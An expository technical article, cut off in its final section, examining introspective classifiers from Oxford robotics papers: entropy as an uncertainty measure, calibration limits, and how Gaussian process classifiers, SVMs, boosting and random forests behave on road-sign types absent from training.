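# Introspective classifiers: expressing more uncertainty on inputs far from the training data

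## What an introspective classifier is, and how this differs from a calibrated one

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to a type of road sign, or a patient's record to a diagnosis. Engineers build a classifier from training data, which are inputs already labelled with their correct classes. A classifier usually outputs a probability for every class, and its confidence is the probability of the class it picks. An introspective classifier's confidence reflects how well its training data prepared it to classify the given input. If engineers train it on two types of road sign and then show it a third, it can only answer with one of the two, but it should give them nearly equal probabilities.

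The idea comes from robotics. Grimmett, Paul and colleagues proposed it in 2013, in *Knowing When We Don't Know*, for robots whose mistakes can injure people. In 2016, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues broadened the argument and tested more classifiers on more data in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*. They objected to the assumption, behind most of the theory of classifiers, that the inputs a system meets in use come from the same source as its training examples. This source is called the training distribution; inputs from it are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. A car that drives for years through changing weather and rebuilt streets routinely meets out-of-distribution inputs.

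Introspection is easily confused with calibration, an older and better-known concept, because both concern whether a classifier's confidence is justified. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It can still be very confident on inputs unlike anything in its training data, so a calibrated classifier is not necessarily introspective.

### Features, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

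A classifier usually turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, instead of comparing photographs pixel by pixel. The Oxford group's road-sign experiments used 200 features, each recording how well a small patch of image matched one part of the picture. Each photograph is therefore a point in a 200-dimensional feature space, and "near" and "far" refer to distances between these points. Engineers may design the features by hand, as in these experiments, or a neural network may learn them. Either way, the distance between two pictures in feature space may not match how similar they look to a person.

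To measure uncertainty, both Oxford papers use normalised entropy. For c classes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … ) / log c

The sum reaches its maximum, log c, when all classes have equal probability, so dividing by log c puts H on a scale from 0 (full certainty) to 1 (full uncertainty). With two classes, a probability of 0.5 gives 1, 0.9 gives 0.47, and 0.99 gives 0.08. The curve is flat in the middle and steep at the ends. At a probability of 0.7, the normalised entropy is still 0.88, which looks close to the maximum even though a prediction at 0.7 is a good deal better than a coin toss.

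Uncertainty about a class can have two different sources. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, separate them by imagining an ideal classifier that has learned the true distribution of features and classes exactly. Even this classifier makes mistakes, because two inputs with identical features can belong to different classes. This ambiguity in the input itself is aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the difference between the ideal classifier and the real one, which learned from a limited, perhaps unrepresentative sample under assumptions that may be wrong. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

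Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of model and features. For example, a classifier might have to tell whether a traffic light is red or green from a black-and-white close-up of the single lit lamp. Its uncertainty is aleatoric if brightness is its only feature, but disappears if colour is added.

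Normalised entropy does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a classifier averages the predictions of ten different models that all fit the training data equally well. For a badly smudged sign, all ten models give "stop" a probability of 0.5. For a sign of an unfamiliar type, five models give it 0.99 and the other five 0.01. In both cases the average is 0.5 and the normalised entropy is 1. The usual way to separate the two kinds, which Gillis and Trappenberg describe along with its critics, is to average the entropies of the ten models' predictions and subtract that average from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The result, an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty, is 1 − 1 = 0 for the smudged sign and 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 for the unfamiliar one. Whether a classifier is qualified to judge an input depends on its epistemic uncertainty, but the Oxford papers evaluate this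 with normalised entropy, which also counts the other kind.

### What "appropriate" confidence could mean

The 2013 paper defines introspective capacity as the ability to temper overconfident answers by assessing "how qualified the system is to make a judgement on the current test datum". The 2016 paper defines it more broadly, as "the ability to associate an appropriate assessment of confidence with any test case". This later definition doesn't mention the training data, but Grimmett and colleagues suggest that a key ingredient in achieving introspection is that uncertainty can increase with the distance between an input and the training data.

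Both papers contrast introspection with precision and recall, the scores roboticists usually used to choose their classifiers. Precision is the share of inputs labelled positive that are positive, and recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. Computing them normally means counting the answers on each side of a 0.5 probability threshold, which ignores how far each answer was from 0.5. For example, two traffic-light detectors might miss the same 90 lights out of 1,000, with one giving the missed lights a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.001. Both have a recall of 91%, but a car that brakes whenever the probability of a light exceeds 0.1 will stop for all 90 missed lights with the first detector and none of them with the second.

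Something similar happened with real detectors in the 2013 experiments. Five traffic-light detectors had F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) between 0.940 and 0.956, but when all five missed the same light in one image, some were highly uncertain and others almost sure. The authors called high precision and recall desirable but insufficient, which seems right whatever one thinks of their remedy.

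The 2016 paper uses "appropriate" in three senses without quite separating them. On what can be called the distance reading, uncertainty should rise as an input gets farther from the training data, a property later literature calls distance awareness. On the separation reading, a classifier should be highly uncertain when it is wrong and less uncertain when it is right. A later correction to the paper builds on this reading, using two invented classifiers that err equally often but at different levels of confidence. On the frequency reading, the degree of uncertainty should match how often the classifier is wrong. All three are satisfied together in many ordinary cases, which is presumably why the paper moves between them so freely, but it is not hard to find cases where they conflict.

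A stop sign half covered in snow may have features far from every training example, and the classifier may still correctly pick "stop" because enough of the octagon shows. Its uncertainty should be high on the distance reading, but low on the separation reading because the answer is right. The frequency reading applies only to groups of signs. If the classifier gets 95 of 100 snowy signs right, its confidence on them should be 0.95, however far they lie from the training data.

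An input can be close to the training data and still be ambiguous. At low resolution, 30 and 80 speed-limit signs can share a region of feature space, so a new sign may land among hundreds of training examples, half of them 30s and half 80s. The proper confidence there is 0.5, but distance gives no reason for uncertainty. The separation reading cannot be satisfied either. About half of the answers in this region will be correct and the features don't distinguish them from the incorrect ones, so even the ideal classifier of Detavernier and De Bock would give some correct answers with high uncertainty. Grimmett and colleagues argue that far inputs are more likely to be misclassified, but they compare far inputs with an input in the middle of a dense cluster from one class, which leaves out dense regions where the classes mix.

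A third case is a classifier that is unsure of everything. Suppose it gives confidence 0.55 to every answer and is right 90% of the time. All its mistakes come with high uncertainty (a normalised entropy of 0.99), as half of the separation reading requires, but so do all its correct answers. It understates its accuracy by 35 points, and its uncertainty is the same near the training data and far from them. Grimmett and colleagues conclude that such a classifier is perhaps introspective but less useful than one that can also be confident when correct. They add that there is too little information in its behaviour to judge. A classifier can even meet the frequency reading perfectly and still be worthless, if it gives 0.5 to everything and is right half the time.

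Confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones without matching how often the answers are right, because separation depends only on the order of the scores. Detavernier and De Bock judge a measure of reliability by rejecting answers in order from least to most reliable. With a perfect measure, every wrong answer is rejected before any right one. Confidence of 0.51 for each wrong answer and 0.52 for each right one would pass this test perfectly, though both numbers are badly off as probabilities.

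The paper's version of the frequency reading has a further problem. Grimmett and colleagues propose that classifications with an uncertainty of 0.9 should be wrong one time in ten, on average. But they measure uncertainty as normalised entropy, and with two classes, a normalised entropy of 0.9 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.684. If that confidence is accurate, 32% of such answers are wrong. An error rate of one in ten corresponds to a normalised entropy of 0.47. Most likely, they wrote "uncertainty" where they meant "confidence", and with that change the proposal is simply calibration.

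Using the right number would not fix an entropy version in general, because with more than two classes entropy no longer determines the error rate. Over three classes, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a normalised entropy of 0.63, and so do probabilities of about 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11. Yet half the answers should be wrong in the first case and about 23% in the second.

Anyone with labelled test inputs can check separation and frequency by counting. The distance reading differs because it describes a mechanism. Distance from the training data can be computed without labels, but it is useful only to the extent that distant inputs are the ones the classifier gets wrong.

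### Why uncertainty should grow with distance

We should expect a classifier to be more uncertain far from its training data because many models fit the same finite set of examples. These models must roughly agree where there is training data, but they can differ elsewhere. A classifier that uses only one of them will apply it even in regions where other, equally well-supported models give the opposite answer.

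The alternative is to average over all the models, each weighted by how probable it is given the training data. In symbols, with D for the training data,

p(class | input, D) = ∫ p(class | input, m) p(m | D) dm

where m runs over the models in the chosen family. Where the models agree, the average is as confident as they are. Where they conflict, it moves towards an even split. Both Oxford papers regard this averaging as central to introspection, and they attribute to it the behaviour of the Gaussian process classifier, the averaging method that they recommend over methods which keep a single model.

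In a small example of the effect, each input has two features, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. All training examples lie between −1 and 1 horizontally. Class A fills the area above height 0.1 and the other class fills the area below −0.1, leaving an empty strip between them. Any straight line that stays inside the strip between −1 and 1 separates the training data perfectly. All such lines have equal weight, spread evenly over their slopes and their heights at the centre. Each line assigns probability 0.95 to class A for inputs above it and 0.95 to the other class for inputs below it. The test input stays at height 0.5 while it moves right, away from the training data.

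| Horizontal position | Lines that pass above the input | Averaged probability of class A | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (among the training data) | 0% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 45% | 0.54 | 0.99 |

The flattest line, which runs along the middle of the strip, would give 0.95 at all of these positions. The training data give no reason to prefer it to a line that tilts slightly, but at position 100 the two lines are several units apart in height.

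The same example shows a gap in the argument. If we move the input straight up instead, to height 100 above the centre, it is as far from the training data as before, but every line passes below it and the averaged probability of class A is still 0.95. This happens because straight lines spread apart along the boundary between the classes but hardly at all across it. The Oxford papers also illustrate their argument with straight lines, but they use only one distant input, so their illustration doesn't reveal this problem.

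A more flexible family of models, whose boundaries can bend wherever the data don't rule it out, closes the gap. For a Gaussian process classifier, this flexibility depends on the kernel, the function that specifies how similar two inputs are. One of the two kernels in the Oxford experiments, the squared exponential, sets the similarity of inputs at distance d to exp(−d²/2l²), where l is a length that training adjusts. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of l and 0.01 at three times l. The training examples therefore have almost no effect on the prediction for an input several lengths away from all of them, in any direction, and the prediction returns to its initial even split.

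So averaging alone does not produce distance awareness. The family must contain models that disagree in every direction, and the kernel must place unfamiliar inputs far from the training data. Grimmett and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee the kernel will do this.

### Calibration, and the population it refers to

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard definition of calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, the probability that a prediction is correct, given confidence p, must equal p for all p between 0 and 1.

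Testing this exactly would take infinitely many predictions, so people approximate. They sort the test predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the accuracy, the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (size of bin / total) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

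Guo and colleagues compared the average confidence of two image classifiers with their accuracy. A small network of 1990s design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In further tests on networks of the same type as the 110-layer one, the expected calibration error (ECE) grew as the networks were made deeper or wider. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, newer networks are often better calibrated than the ones in that study. *V-ECE* (2026) lists the known faults of the ECE: the estimate is biased, tends to come out too high, and depends on the number of bins chosen.

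The fault that matters for introspection is a different one, and it would remain with infinite data and perfect bins. Suppose that somebody tests a classifier on 10,000 familiar inputs, to each of which it gives confidence 0.95, and that 9,500 of the answers are right. On these it is perfectly calibrated. The test also includes 100 inputs far from the training data. The classifier gives each of them confidence 0.99, and 50 answers are right. The gap on the familiar inputs is zero and the gap on the far ones is 49 percentage points. But the far inputs are 100 out of 10,100, so

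ECE = (10,000/10,100) × 0 + (100/10,100) × 0.49 ≈ 0.005

or about half a percentage point. By the usual standards this is an excellent score. The classifier is nonetheless most confident exactly where its answers are no better than a coin toss between two classes.

One alternative to the average is the largest gap in any bin, which Guo and colleagues recommend for high-risk uses. Whether it reveals the gap on the far inputs depends on where the bin edges happen to fall. With twenty bins of equal width, 0.95 and 0.99 are in different bins, and the largest gap is 49 points. With ten, they share a bin, and the largest gap is again half a point. If the classifier had given the far inputs a confidence of 0.95 like all the others, no choice of bins could have separated them.

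The score changes with the mixture of inputs, even when the classifier stays the same. With 10,000 far inputs instead of 100, and the classifier still right on half of them, the ECE is 24.5 points. On the far inputs alone it is 49. A classifier is therefore calibrated only with respect to some population of inputs. Guo and colleagues define calibration using a probability over a joint distribution of inputs and labels, and *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) explicitly defines a predictor as calibrated "on a distribution". People often leave out the population when they speak of "a calibrated classifier". It is nearly always a held-out part of the data that also supplied the training examples, and good calibration there is a weak guide to how the classifier behaves on other inputs.

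Even a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on the right mixture can be overconfident on the far inputs. If it gave every one of the 10,100 inputs a confidence of 0.9455, the overall share of right answers (9,550 out of 10,100), its ECE would be zero, but its confidence on the far inputs would still be almost 45 points too high. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use the term grouping loss for the general phenomenon, in which inputs with the same confidence can have very different true probabilities because calibration only constrains their average. They found it in modern vision and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

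Correcting the confidence scores afterwards cannot undo this. Temperature scaling, the method that Guo and colleagues found most effective, divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. They choose this number using data they assume comes from the training distribution, and apply it to every input. If an input near the training data and one far from it produce the same raw scores, they still have the same confidence after the correction.

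Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires the scores to match the outcomes within many subsets of the inputs as well as on average, and "inputs far from the training data" could be one of the subsets. But a large error on a rare subset can still come out small. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) defines the error for a subset as an average over all inputs, with those outside the subset counting as zero. For the 100 far inputs above, the error is 0.49 × 100/10,100, the same half a point. Recovering the 49 points requires dividing by the subset's share of all inputs.

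That division is easy once somebody has collected and labelled 100 far inputs. The Oxford group worried about inputs that nobody foresaw when the robot left the laboratory. No such sample exists for those inputs, so there is no known share to divide by. Their distance from the training data can still be measured as each one arrives.

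## Road signs the classifiers had never seen

In its simplest test of introspection, the Oxford group trained classifiers on two types of road sign and then showed them others. The photographs came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of more than 50,000 images of 42 types of sign. Grimmett and colleagues arbitrarily chose "stop" (a red octagon) and "lorries prohibited" (a black lorry inside a red ring) for training. They kept five other types for the test: roadworks ahead, right ahead, keep left, yield and a speed limit. Every answer on these five types is wrong, so the ideal normalised entropy is 1.

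In *Semantic Categorization of Outdoor Scenes with Uncertainty Estimates*, Paul, Triebel and colleagues (2012) had already complained that robots' classifiers force every unknown object into one of the known classes. They proposed a Gaussian process classifier (GPC) that could provide uncertainty estimates when the training data lacked some of the classes. The road-sign experiment compares this kind of classifier with methods that were more common in robotics.

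### The two versions of the experiment

In 2013 the group compared five classifiers. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), two were GPCs, and the fifth was LogitBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. One SVM and one GPC used a linear kernel, and the other SVM and GPC used the squared exponential kernel, which is usually called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel in SVMs.

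The group first checked that all five classifiers could do the ordinary task, training each on 200 signs of each type and testing it on another 200 of each. None produced any false alarms. LogitBoost missed 3.5% of the signs, and the others missed 1% or less. The group then retrained the classifiers on all 800 signs and tested them on 500 roadworks signs. To make sure the result did not depend on a lucky choice of data, they repeated the test ten times for each of the five unseen types, each time with new samples of signs and a new random set of the 200 image patches that define the features.

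The 2016 paper added a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees, and the informative vector machine (IVM), a version of the GPC that needs less computation. It used 400 training signs instead of 800, tested 200 signs of each unseen type, and repeated everything forty times. This time all seven classifiers separated the held-out stop and lorry signs without error, so precision and recall gave no basis for choosing between them.

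For each paper, the table gives the mean normalised entropy on five unseen types of sign, ordered from the type on which the squared exponential GPC was most confident to the type on which it was least confident. A single row may therefore show different types of sign for the two papers. The averages are simple means of the five rows.

| | LogitBoost | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Linear GPC | Squared exponential GPC | IVM | Random forest |
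|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.255 | 0.155 | 0.259 | – | – |
| 2013 | 0.012 | 0.076 | 0.310 | 0.286 | 0.487 | – | – |
| 2013 | 0.015 | 0.106 | 0.313 | 0.245 | 0.504 | – | – |
| 2013 | 0.021 | 0.634 | 0.306 | 0.680 | 0.723 | – | – |
| 2013 | 0.017 | 0.642 | 0.335 | 0.811 | 0.804 | – | – |
| **2013 average** | 0.014 | 0.300 | 0.304 | 0.435 | 0.555 | – | – |
| 2016 | 0.008 | 0.315 | 0.407 | 0.569 | 0.546 | 0.539 | 0.394 |
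| 2016 | 0.014 | 0.177 | 0.488 | 0.585 | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.668 |
| 2016 | 0.019 | 0.664 | 0.476 | 0.776 | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.756 |
| 2016 | 0.016 | 0.494 | 0.537 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.794 | 0.736 |
| 2016 | 0.059 | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.925 | 0.934 | 0.931 | 0.904 |
| **2016 average** | 0.023 | 0.471 | 0.510 | 0.726 | 0.717 | 0.724 | 0.692 |

In all ten rows, the squared exponential GPC is more uncertain than both SVMs, and both SVMs are more uncertain than LogitBoost. The rest of the order is less consistent. In 2013 the linear GPC was more confident than the RBF SVM on three of the five types, even though the linear GPC averages over models and the RBF SVM keeps only one.

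The entropies make the classifiers look a little more uncertain than they are, because the entropy curve is so flat near its top. In the third row for 2013, the squared exponential GPC's entropy of 0.504 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.89, the RBF SVM's 0.313 to 0.94, the linear GPC's 0.245 to 0.96, the linear SVM's 0.106 to 0.986 and LogitBoost's 0.015 to 0.9986. Even the best classifier in the row was therefore about 89% sure of an answer that could not be right. The GPCs' confidence came down to about 0.65 only on the last type in 2016.

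Histograms in the 2016 paper show that all seven classifiers were confident on new images of stop and lorry signs, which they had been trained to recognise. A high score in this test therefore doesn't come from being equally uncertain about every sign. But neither paper reports how often an unseen sign received a higher entropy than a familiar one, which an engineer would need to know before setting a threshold.

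### How each classifier produces its probabilities

An SVM looks for the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest margin to the nearest training examples on either side. For a new input x it computes a score

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

Here the xᵢ are the training examples, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of the example, and k is the kernel. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b, called the bias. Most of the weights are zero. The examples with non-zero weights, which fix the position of the boundary, are the support vectors. The sign of f gives the class, but f can be any number, so it needs converting to a probability. The usual tool for this is Platt's method, an S-shaped curve

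p = 1 / (1 + exp(A f(x) + B))

with A and B chosen to fit examples kept out of the main training.

If A is −2 and B is 0, a score of 1 becomes a probability of 0.88, a score of 2 becomes 0.98, and a score of 5 becomes 0.99995. With a linear kernel, the score is proportional to the distance from the boundary. A sign far from the boundary on the "stop" side therefore gets a probability near 1 even if no training example is near it, while a sign on the boundary gets 0.5. This fits what Grimmett and colleagues call the SVMs' inconsistent levels of uncertainty. In 2013, the linear SVM's average uncertainty was 0.642 on one unseen type of sign and 0.043 on another.

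LogitBoost builds its score in stages. It fits a small decision tree to the training data, then fits another with more weight on the examples that the first handled badly, and so on; the 2016 experiments used 500 rounds. The score f is a weighted sum of the trees' outputs, and the probability is

p = exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(−f))

This is Platt's curve with A fixed at −2 and B at 0, so held-out data are not used to correct the scale of the scores. Training rewards larger scores even for examples already on the correct side, and little limits this growth when two classes are as easy to separate as stop and lorry signs. A score of only 3.3 is enough to produce the entropy of 0.015 in the third row. A tree compares features with thresholds, so every possible input falls into some region to which the training data assigned a value. The formula does not reduce the score when no training examples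 are near the input.

A random forest also uses decision trees, 500 of them in the 2016 paper, but trains them independently. Each tree uses a random part of the training data and a random selection of features, about 14 of the 200, and the probability of a class is the share of trees that vote for it. If 407 of the 500 trees vote "stop", the probability is 0.81 and the normalised entropy is 0.69, which was the forest's average entropy on unseen signs. Grimmett and colleagues compare this to drawing 500 boundaries at random from the set of plausible ones and averaging their answers. Unlike the averaging in a GPC, this method gives every tree the same weight, regardless of how well it fits the data.

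But the forest's disagreement is not necessarily related to distance from the training data. Any straight path out of the data eventually crosses the last threshold that any tree applies. Beyond that point no vote changes, so the level of disagreement stays the same, whether 260 or 490 trees are voting "stop".

### The Gaussian process classifier

A GPC begins with a latent function f, which assigns an unobserved score f(x) to every possible input x. Before training, it assumes that the scores follow a Gaussian process, so the scores of any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The kernel determines how strongly the scores of two inputs vary together. The training labels then narrow down which functions are plausible. For a new input, the classifier produces a distribution of scores with mean μ and variance σ². This distribution cannot be calculated exactly, so the group used expectation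 propagation, a standard method that approximates it with a normal distribution.

The classifier then converts every plausible score to a probability and averages the results. If the S-shaped curve is Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the average has a simple form:

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

The papers leave the average as an integral, but the formula takes only a few steps to derive. Φ(f) is the probability that a standard normal variable z is smaller than f. Averaging over f therefore gives the probability that z − f is negative. The difference z − f is itself normal, with mean −μ and variance 1 + σ², and the formula follows. (The 2013 paper describes a logistic curve instead of Φ. Its average has no closed form, but it behaves in much the same way.)

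For a stop sign close to many training examples, the values might be μ = 2 and σ² = 0.1. Dividing 2 by √1.1 gives 1.91, and p is about 0.97. For a sign far from the training data, they might be μ = 0.2 and σ² = 4. Dividing 0.2 by √5 gives 0.09, and p is about 0.54, with a normalised entropy above 0.99.

The mean and variance both changed between these signs, but most of the caution in this example comes from the mean falling towards zero. Converting only the far sign's mean score gives Φ(0.2) = 0.58, which is already close to an even split. A large variance matters much more when the mean stays high. With μ = 2 and σ² = 4, averaging lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.81.

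The main drawback of a GPC is the memory and computation it needs. It has to store and process a table of covariances between all pairs of training examples, which for 400 signs has 160,000 entries. The IVM keeps only a subset of the examples, called the active set, which it builds by repeatedly adding the example that most reduces the entropy of its current distribution over scores. Grimmett and colleagues stopped at 40% of the training data, or 160 signs, which cuts the table to 25,600 entries. The IVM still averages over models in the same way as the full GPC.

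The IVM discards 60% of its examples, but it was no less introspective than the full GPC on unseen signs, averaging 0.724 to the GPC's 0.717. The group suggest that the IVM's software, which came from a different library, chose better kernel settings. If so, this incidental difference in software offset any loss of introspection from discarding examples.

### Two limits far from the training data

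The formulas also determine what happens when an input moves very far from the training data. The papers don't work this out, so the two limits below are derived here from the formulas.

The first limitation concerns the linear GPC. With a linear kernel, every plausible score function is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. As an input moves outwards along a ray from the origin, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ both eventually grow in proportion to its distance t from the origin. The factor t then cancels in the formula for p, so the probability tends to Φ(m/s), where m and s are the rates at which μ and σ grow along that ray. This limit is 0.5 only if m is zero, which means the ray runs parallel to the average boundary.

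With m = 1 and s = 0.5, and with both μ and σ zero at the origin, the numbers are as follows.

| Distance t | Linear GPC | Mean score alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.97 | above 0.999999 |
| 100 | 0.977 | indistinguishable from 1 |

Averaging limits how confident the linear GPC can become, a limit that a single linear boundary lacks. But below that limit, the linear GPC becomes more confident as the input moves away from the training data, when under the distance reading of introspection it should become less confident. In the earlier example with straight lines, moving the input straight up also did not lower the confidence.

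It is therefore surprising that the linear GPC did as well on unseen signs in 2016 as the squared exponential one, with averages of 0.726 and 0.717. If distance had been the main cause of the uncertainty, the squared exponential kernel should have had a clear advantage. One likely explanation is that 400 signs provide very little information about many directions in a space of 200 features. Along such directions s is large compared with m, and the ceiling is low. The unseen signs would then have received uncertain answers because of their direction, regardless of their distance.

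The second limit is that the RBF SVM gives every input far from the training data the same probability, 1 / (1 + exp(Ab + B)). Its kernel falls to zero with distance, so every term of the sum in f(x) disappears and only the bias b remains. Training fixes A, B and b without reference to unfamiliar inputs. If Ab + B happens to be zero, the SVM gives far inputs an even split and looks perfectly introspective, but if it is 5 or −5, the SVM has a confidence of 0.993 on all of them.

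This would explain why the RBF SVM's entropies are so close together. On the third type in the 2013 table, they had a mean of 0.313 and a standard deviation of 0.012, compared with a standard deviation of 0.110 for the squared exponential GPC. The RBF SVM's means for the five types ranged from 0.255 to 0.335, while the GPC's ranged from 0.259 to 0.804. Grimmett and colleagues attribute the narrow spread to probabilities that change only gradually far from the boundary, which is compatible with this limit. The 2016 figures fit this explanation less well, because the RBF SVM's means ranged from 0.407 to 0.641. They would be closer together if all the signs had reached the same constant, so some signs were probably still close enough for the training examples to affect the score.

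The squared exponential GPC uses the same kernel as the SVM, but far from the training data it returns to an even split, because the mean score assumed before training is usually zero. At that distance, the two classifiers differ mainly in that the GPC's score returns to zero and the SVM's to an arbitrary constant. Both Oxford papers attribute the difference to averaging over models, but averaging matters more at intermediate distances.

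The linear classifiers offer a better test of averaging, because neither has a kernel that fades with distance. The linear GPC was more uncertain than the linear SVM in all ten rows, by 0.05 to 0.41. The two also convert scores to probabilities differently, so averaging may not explain the whole difference, but this comparison is the experiment's most direct evidence for its effect.

In the real experiment, signs could not be arbitrarily far from the training data, because each feature is a correlation and so lies between −1 and 1. The limits describe the direction each classifier tends in, and how close a sign comes to them depends on the kernel's settings.

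### How much the numbers moved between the papers

Both papers used the same five unseen types, but the results differed. The linear SVM's average entropy rose from 0.300 to 0.471, and the change for at least one type must have been larger. In 2013 its entropy was 0.106 or less on three types, while in 2016 only two types had values below 0.49. Whichever types these were, at least one rose from 0.106 or less to 0.494 or more, a drop in confidence from about 0.99 to 0.89 or lower.

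The other four classifiers became more uncertain too, and the linear GPC's average uncertainty rose even more than the linear SVM's, from 0.435 to 0.726. The papers don't discuss the change, but the smaller training set is a plausible cause. In the 2016 paper, the group observe that IVMs with larger active sets become more confident, both when they are right and when they are wrong. If larger training sets had the same effect here, that is a weakness in all the classifiers, because more pictures of stop signs and lorry signs don't make a classifier better at identifying a yield sign.

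The stated margins of error do not reliably show how much such results can vary. The 2013 paper gives standard errors for its means of at most 0.0024, which would make the values accurate to about two decimal places. The 2016 paper gives figures of up to 0.239. These are most likely standard deviations between runs, because the standard error of a mean of forty values between 0 and 1 cannot exceed about 0.08. If so, the linear SVM's uncertainty about the same type of sign depended heavily on which signs and image patches a run used.

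After publication, the group discovered a fault in the calibration of the SVMs. The fault matters for their later cost experiments but probably had little effect here, because it shifted only probabilities below 0.0025, and the normalised entropy at 0.0025 is just 0.025.

Grimmett and colleagues expect introspection to be a property of a whole method, such as SVMs in general, more than of an individual trained classifier. The stable part of the ranking supports this. In *Approaches for Efficient and Autonomous Learning in Robotics and Computer Vision* (2014), their co-author Triebel recommends GPCs over SVMs wherever later steps depend on the confidence estimates. But Triebel then modifies a boosting method to make it less overconfident, so LogitBoost's near-certainty about yield signs may reflect this version of boosting more than boosting in general.

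### The 70 km/h sign

Among the unseen sign types in 2016, the 70 km/h speed limit drew the most confident answers. The group attributes this to its resemblance to "lorries prohibited". Both signs have a red ring around a black symbol on white. Many of the 200 image patches cover only a small part of a sign, and a patch that matches a piece of the ring matches it equally well on either sign. The first 2016 row of the table is most likely the 70 km/h sign. If so, the squared exponential GPC's typical confidence on it was about 0.87 and the random forest's about 0.92.

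The GPC worked as designed, giving comparatively low uncertainty because the sign was close to the training data. But a speed limit does not prohibit lorries, so the answer was as wrong as it was for a yield sign. People building a robot would most like to catch unfamiliar objects that look like familiar ones, since objects that resemble nothing in the training data are easier to notice by other means.

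Grimmett and colleagues write in their discussion that "in truth, we cannot" guarantee that new classes will be far from the training data. Confidence depends on distance in kernel space, the space in which the kernel compares inputs. Training adjusts the kernel to explain the labels of the two known classes, and they write that one can only hope this also puts unknown classes at a distance. They add that points close together in feature space need not be close in kernel space, and that this calls into question whether distance in kernel space is a sensible measure of uncertainty.

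For the two kernels they used, the problem is narrower than this suggests. With the squared exponential kernel, the squared distance between two inputs in kernel space is 2 − 2 exp(−d²/2l²), where d is their distance in feature space. This increases with d, so the kernel never reverses which of two signs is nearer to a given example. With the linear kernel, distances in the two spaces are identical. Training the squared exponential kernel changes only the scale, through the length l. For a sign at distance 3 from a training example, the similarity is 0.01 if l is 1, and 0.88 if l is 6. Stop and lorry signs are so easy to tell apart that both lengths might separate them perfectly, even though they give such different similarities for the new sign.

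The features are the larger risk. If the 200 patches respond almost identically to two different signs, d is close to zero and the similarity is close to 1 for every choice of l, so adjusting the kernel cannot recover the difference between the signs. The same limit applies to features that a neural network learns.

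## Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars: decisions under unequal costs, and the authors' correction

A road-sign classifier's uncertainty matters to a passenger only if it changes what the car does. In the second half of their 2016 paper, Grimmett and colleagues used the same seven classifiers as detectors and used their probabilities to decide whether an imaginary car should stop. They reported that only the classifiers that average over many models avoided disastrous decisions. They later withdrew this claim because they found a fault in the experiment.

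### Three detection tasks

A detector gives the probability that a small window of an image contains a certain kind of object rather than background. The task formally has no unknown classes, because the background examples are supposed to represent everything that isn't the object, but in practice they never cover everything a car will encounter.

The group used three public datasets. The traffic lights came from about 11,000 frames filmed from a car in central Paris. The group split the film so that no physical light appeared in both the training and the test data, and left out yellow, ambiguous and partly hidden lights. The pedestrians came from a Daimler collection with more than 52,000 images of people, and the cars from KITTI, a set of more than 7,400 street photographs from a German city. For traffic lights, the group used the same kind of patch comparisons as for road signs. Pedestrians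 and cars vary more in appearance, so the group described them by the directions of edges in each part of the window, using 950 numbers for a pedestrian and 198 for a car.

The table gives the numbers of objects and background windows in each set, then precision and recall for four of the seven classifiers.

| | Training | Test | RBF SVM | Squared exponential GPC | LogitBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
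| Traffic lights | 250 / 500 | 1,000 / 2,500 | 0.996 / 0.920 | 0.992 / 0.912 | 0.978 / 0.908 | 1.000 / 0.897 |
| Pedestrians | 250 / 500 | 8,000 / 16,000 | 0.959 / 0.869 | 0.956 / 0.874 | 0.961 / 0.794 | 0.984 / 0.598 |
| Cars | 200 / 500 | 2,000 / 5,000 | 0.836 / 0.749 | 0.853 / 0.735 | 0.826 / 0.681 | 0.894 / 0.551 |

By these scores, the RBF SVM and the squared exponential GPC perform about equally well. The random forest looks much worse on the harder tasks. With a threshold of 0.5, it missed about 3,200 of the 8,000 pedestrians, three times as many as the RBF SVM did.

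The group kept the training sets small so that they could see rare, disastrous errors. Larger training sets make these errors rarer without eliminating them. They argue that a robot that works for years would still make such errors, but a test set of a few thousand windows might not reveal any.

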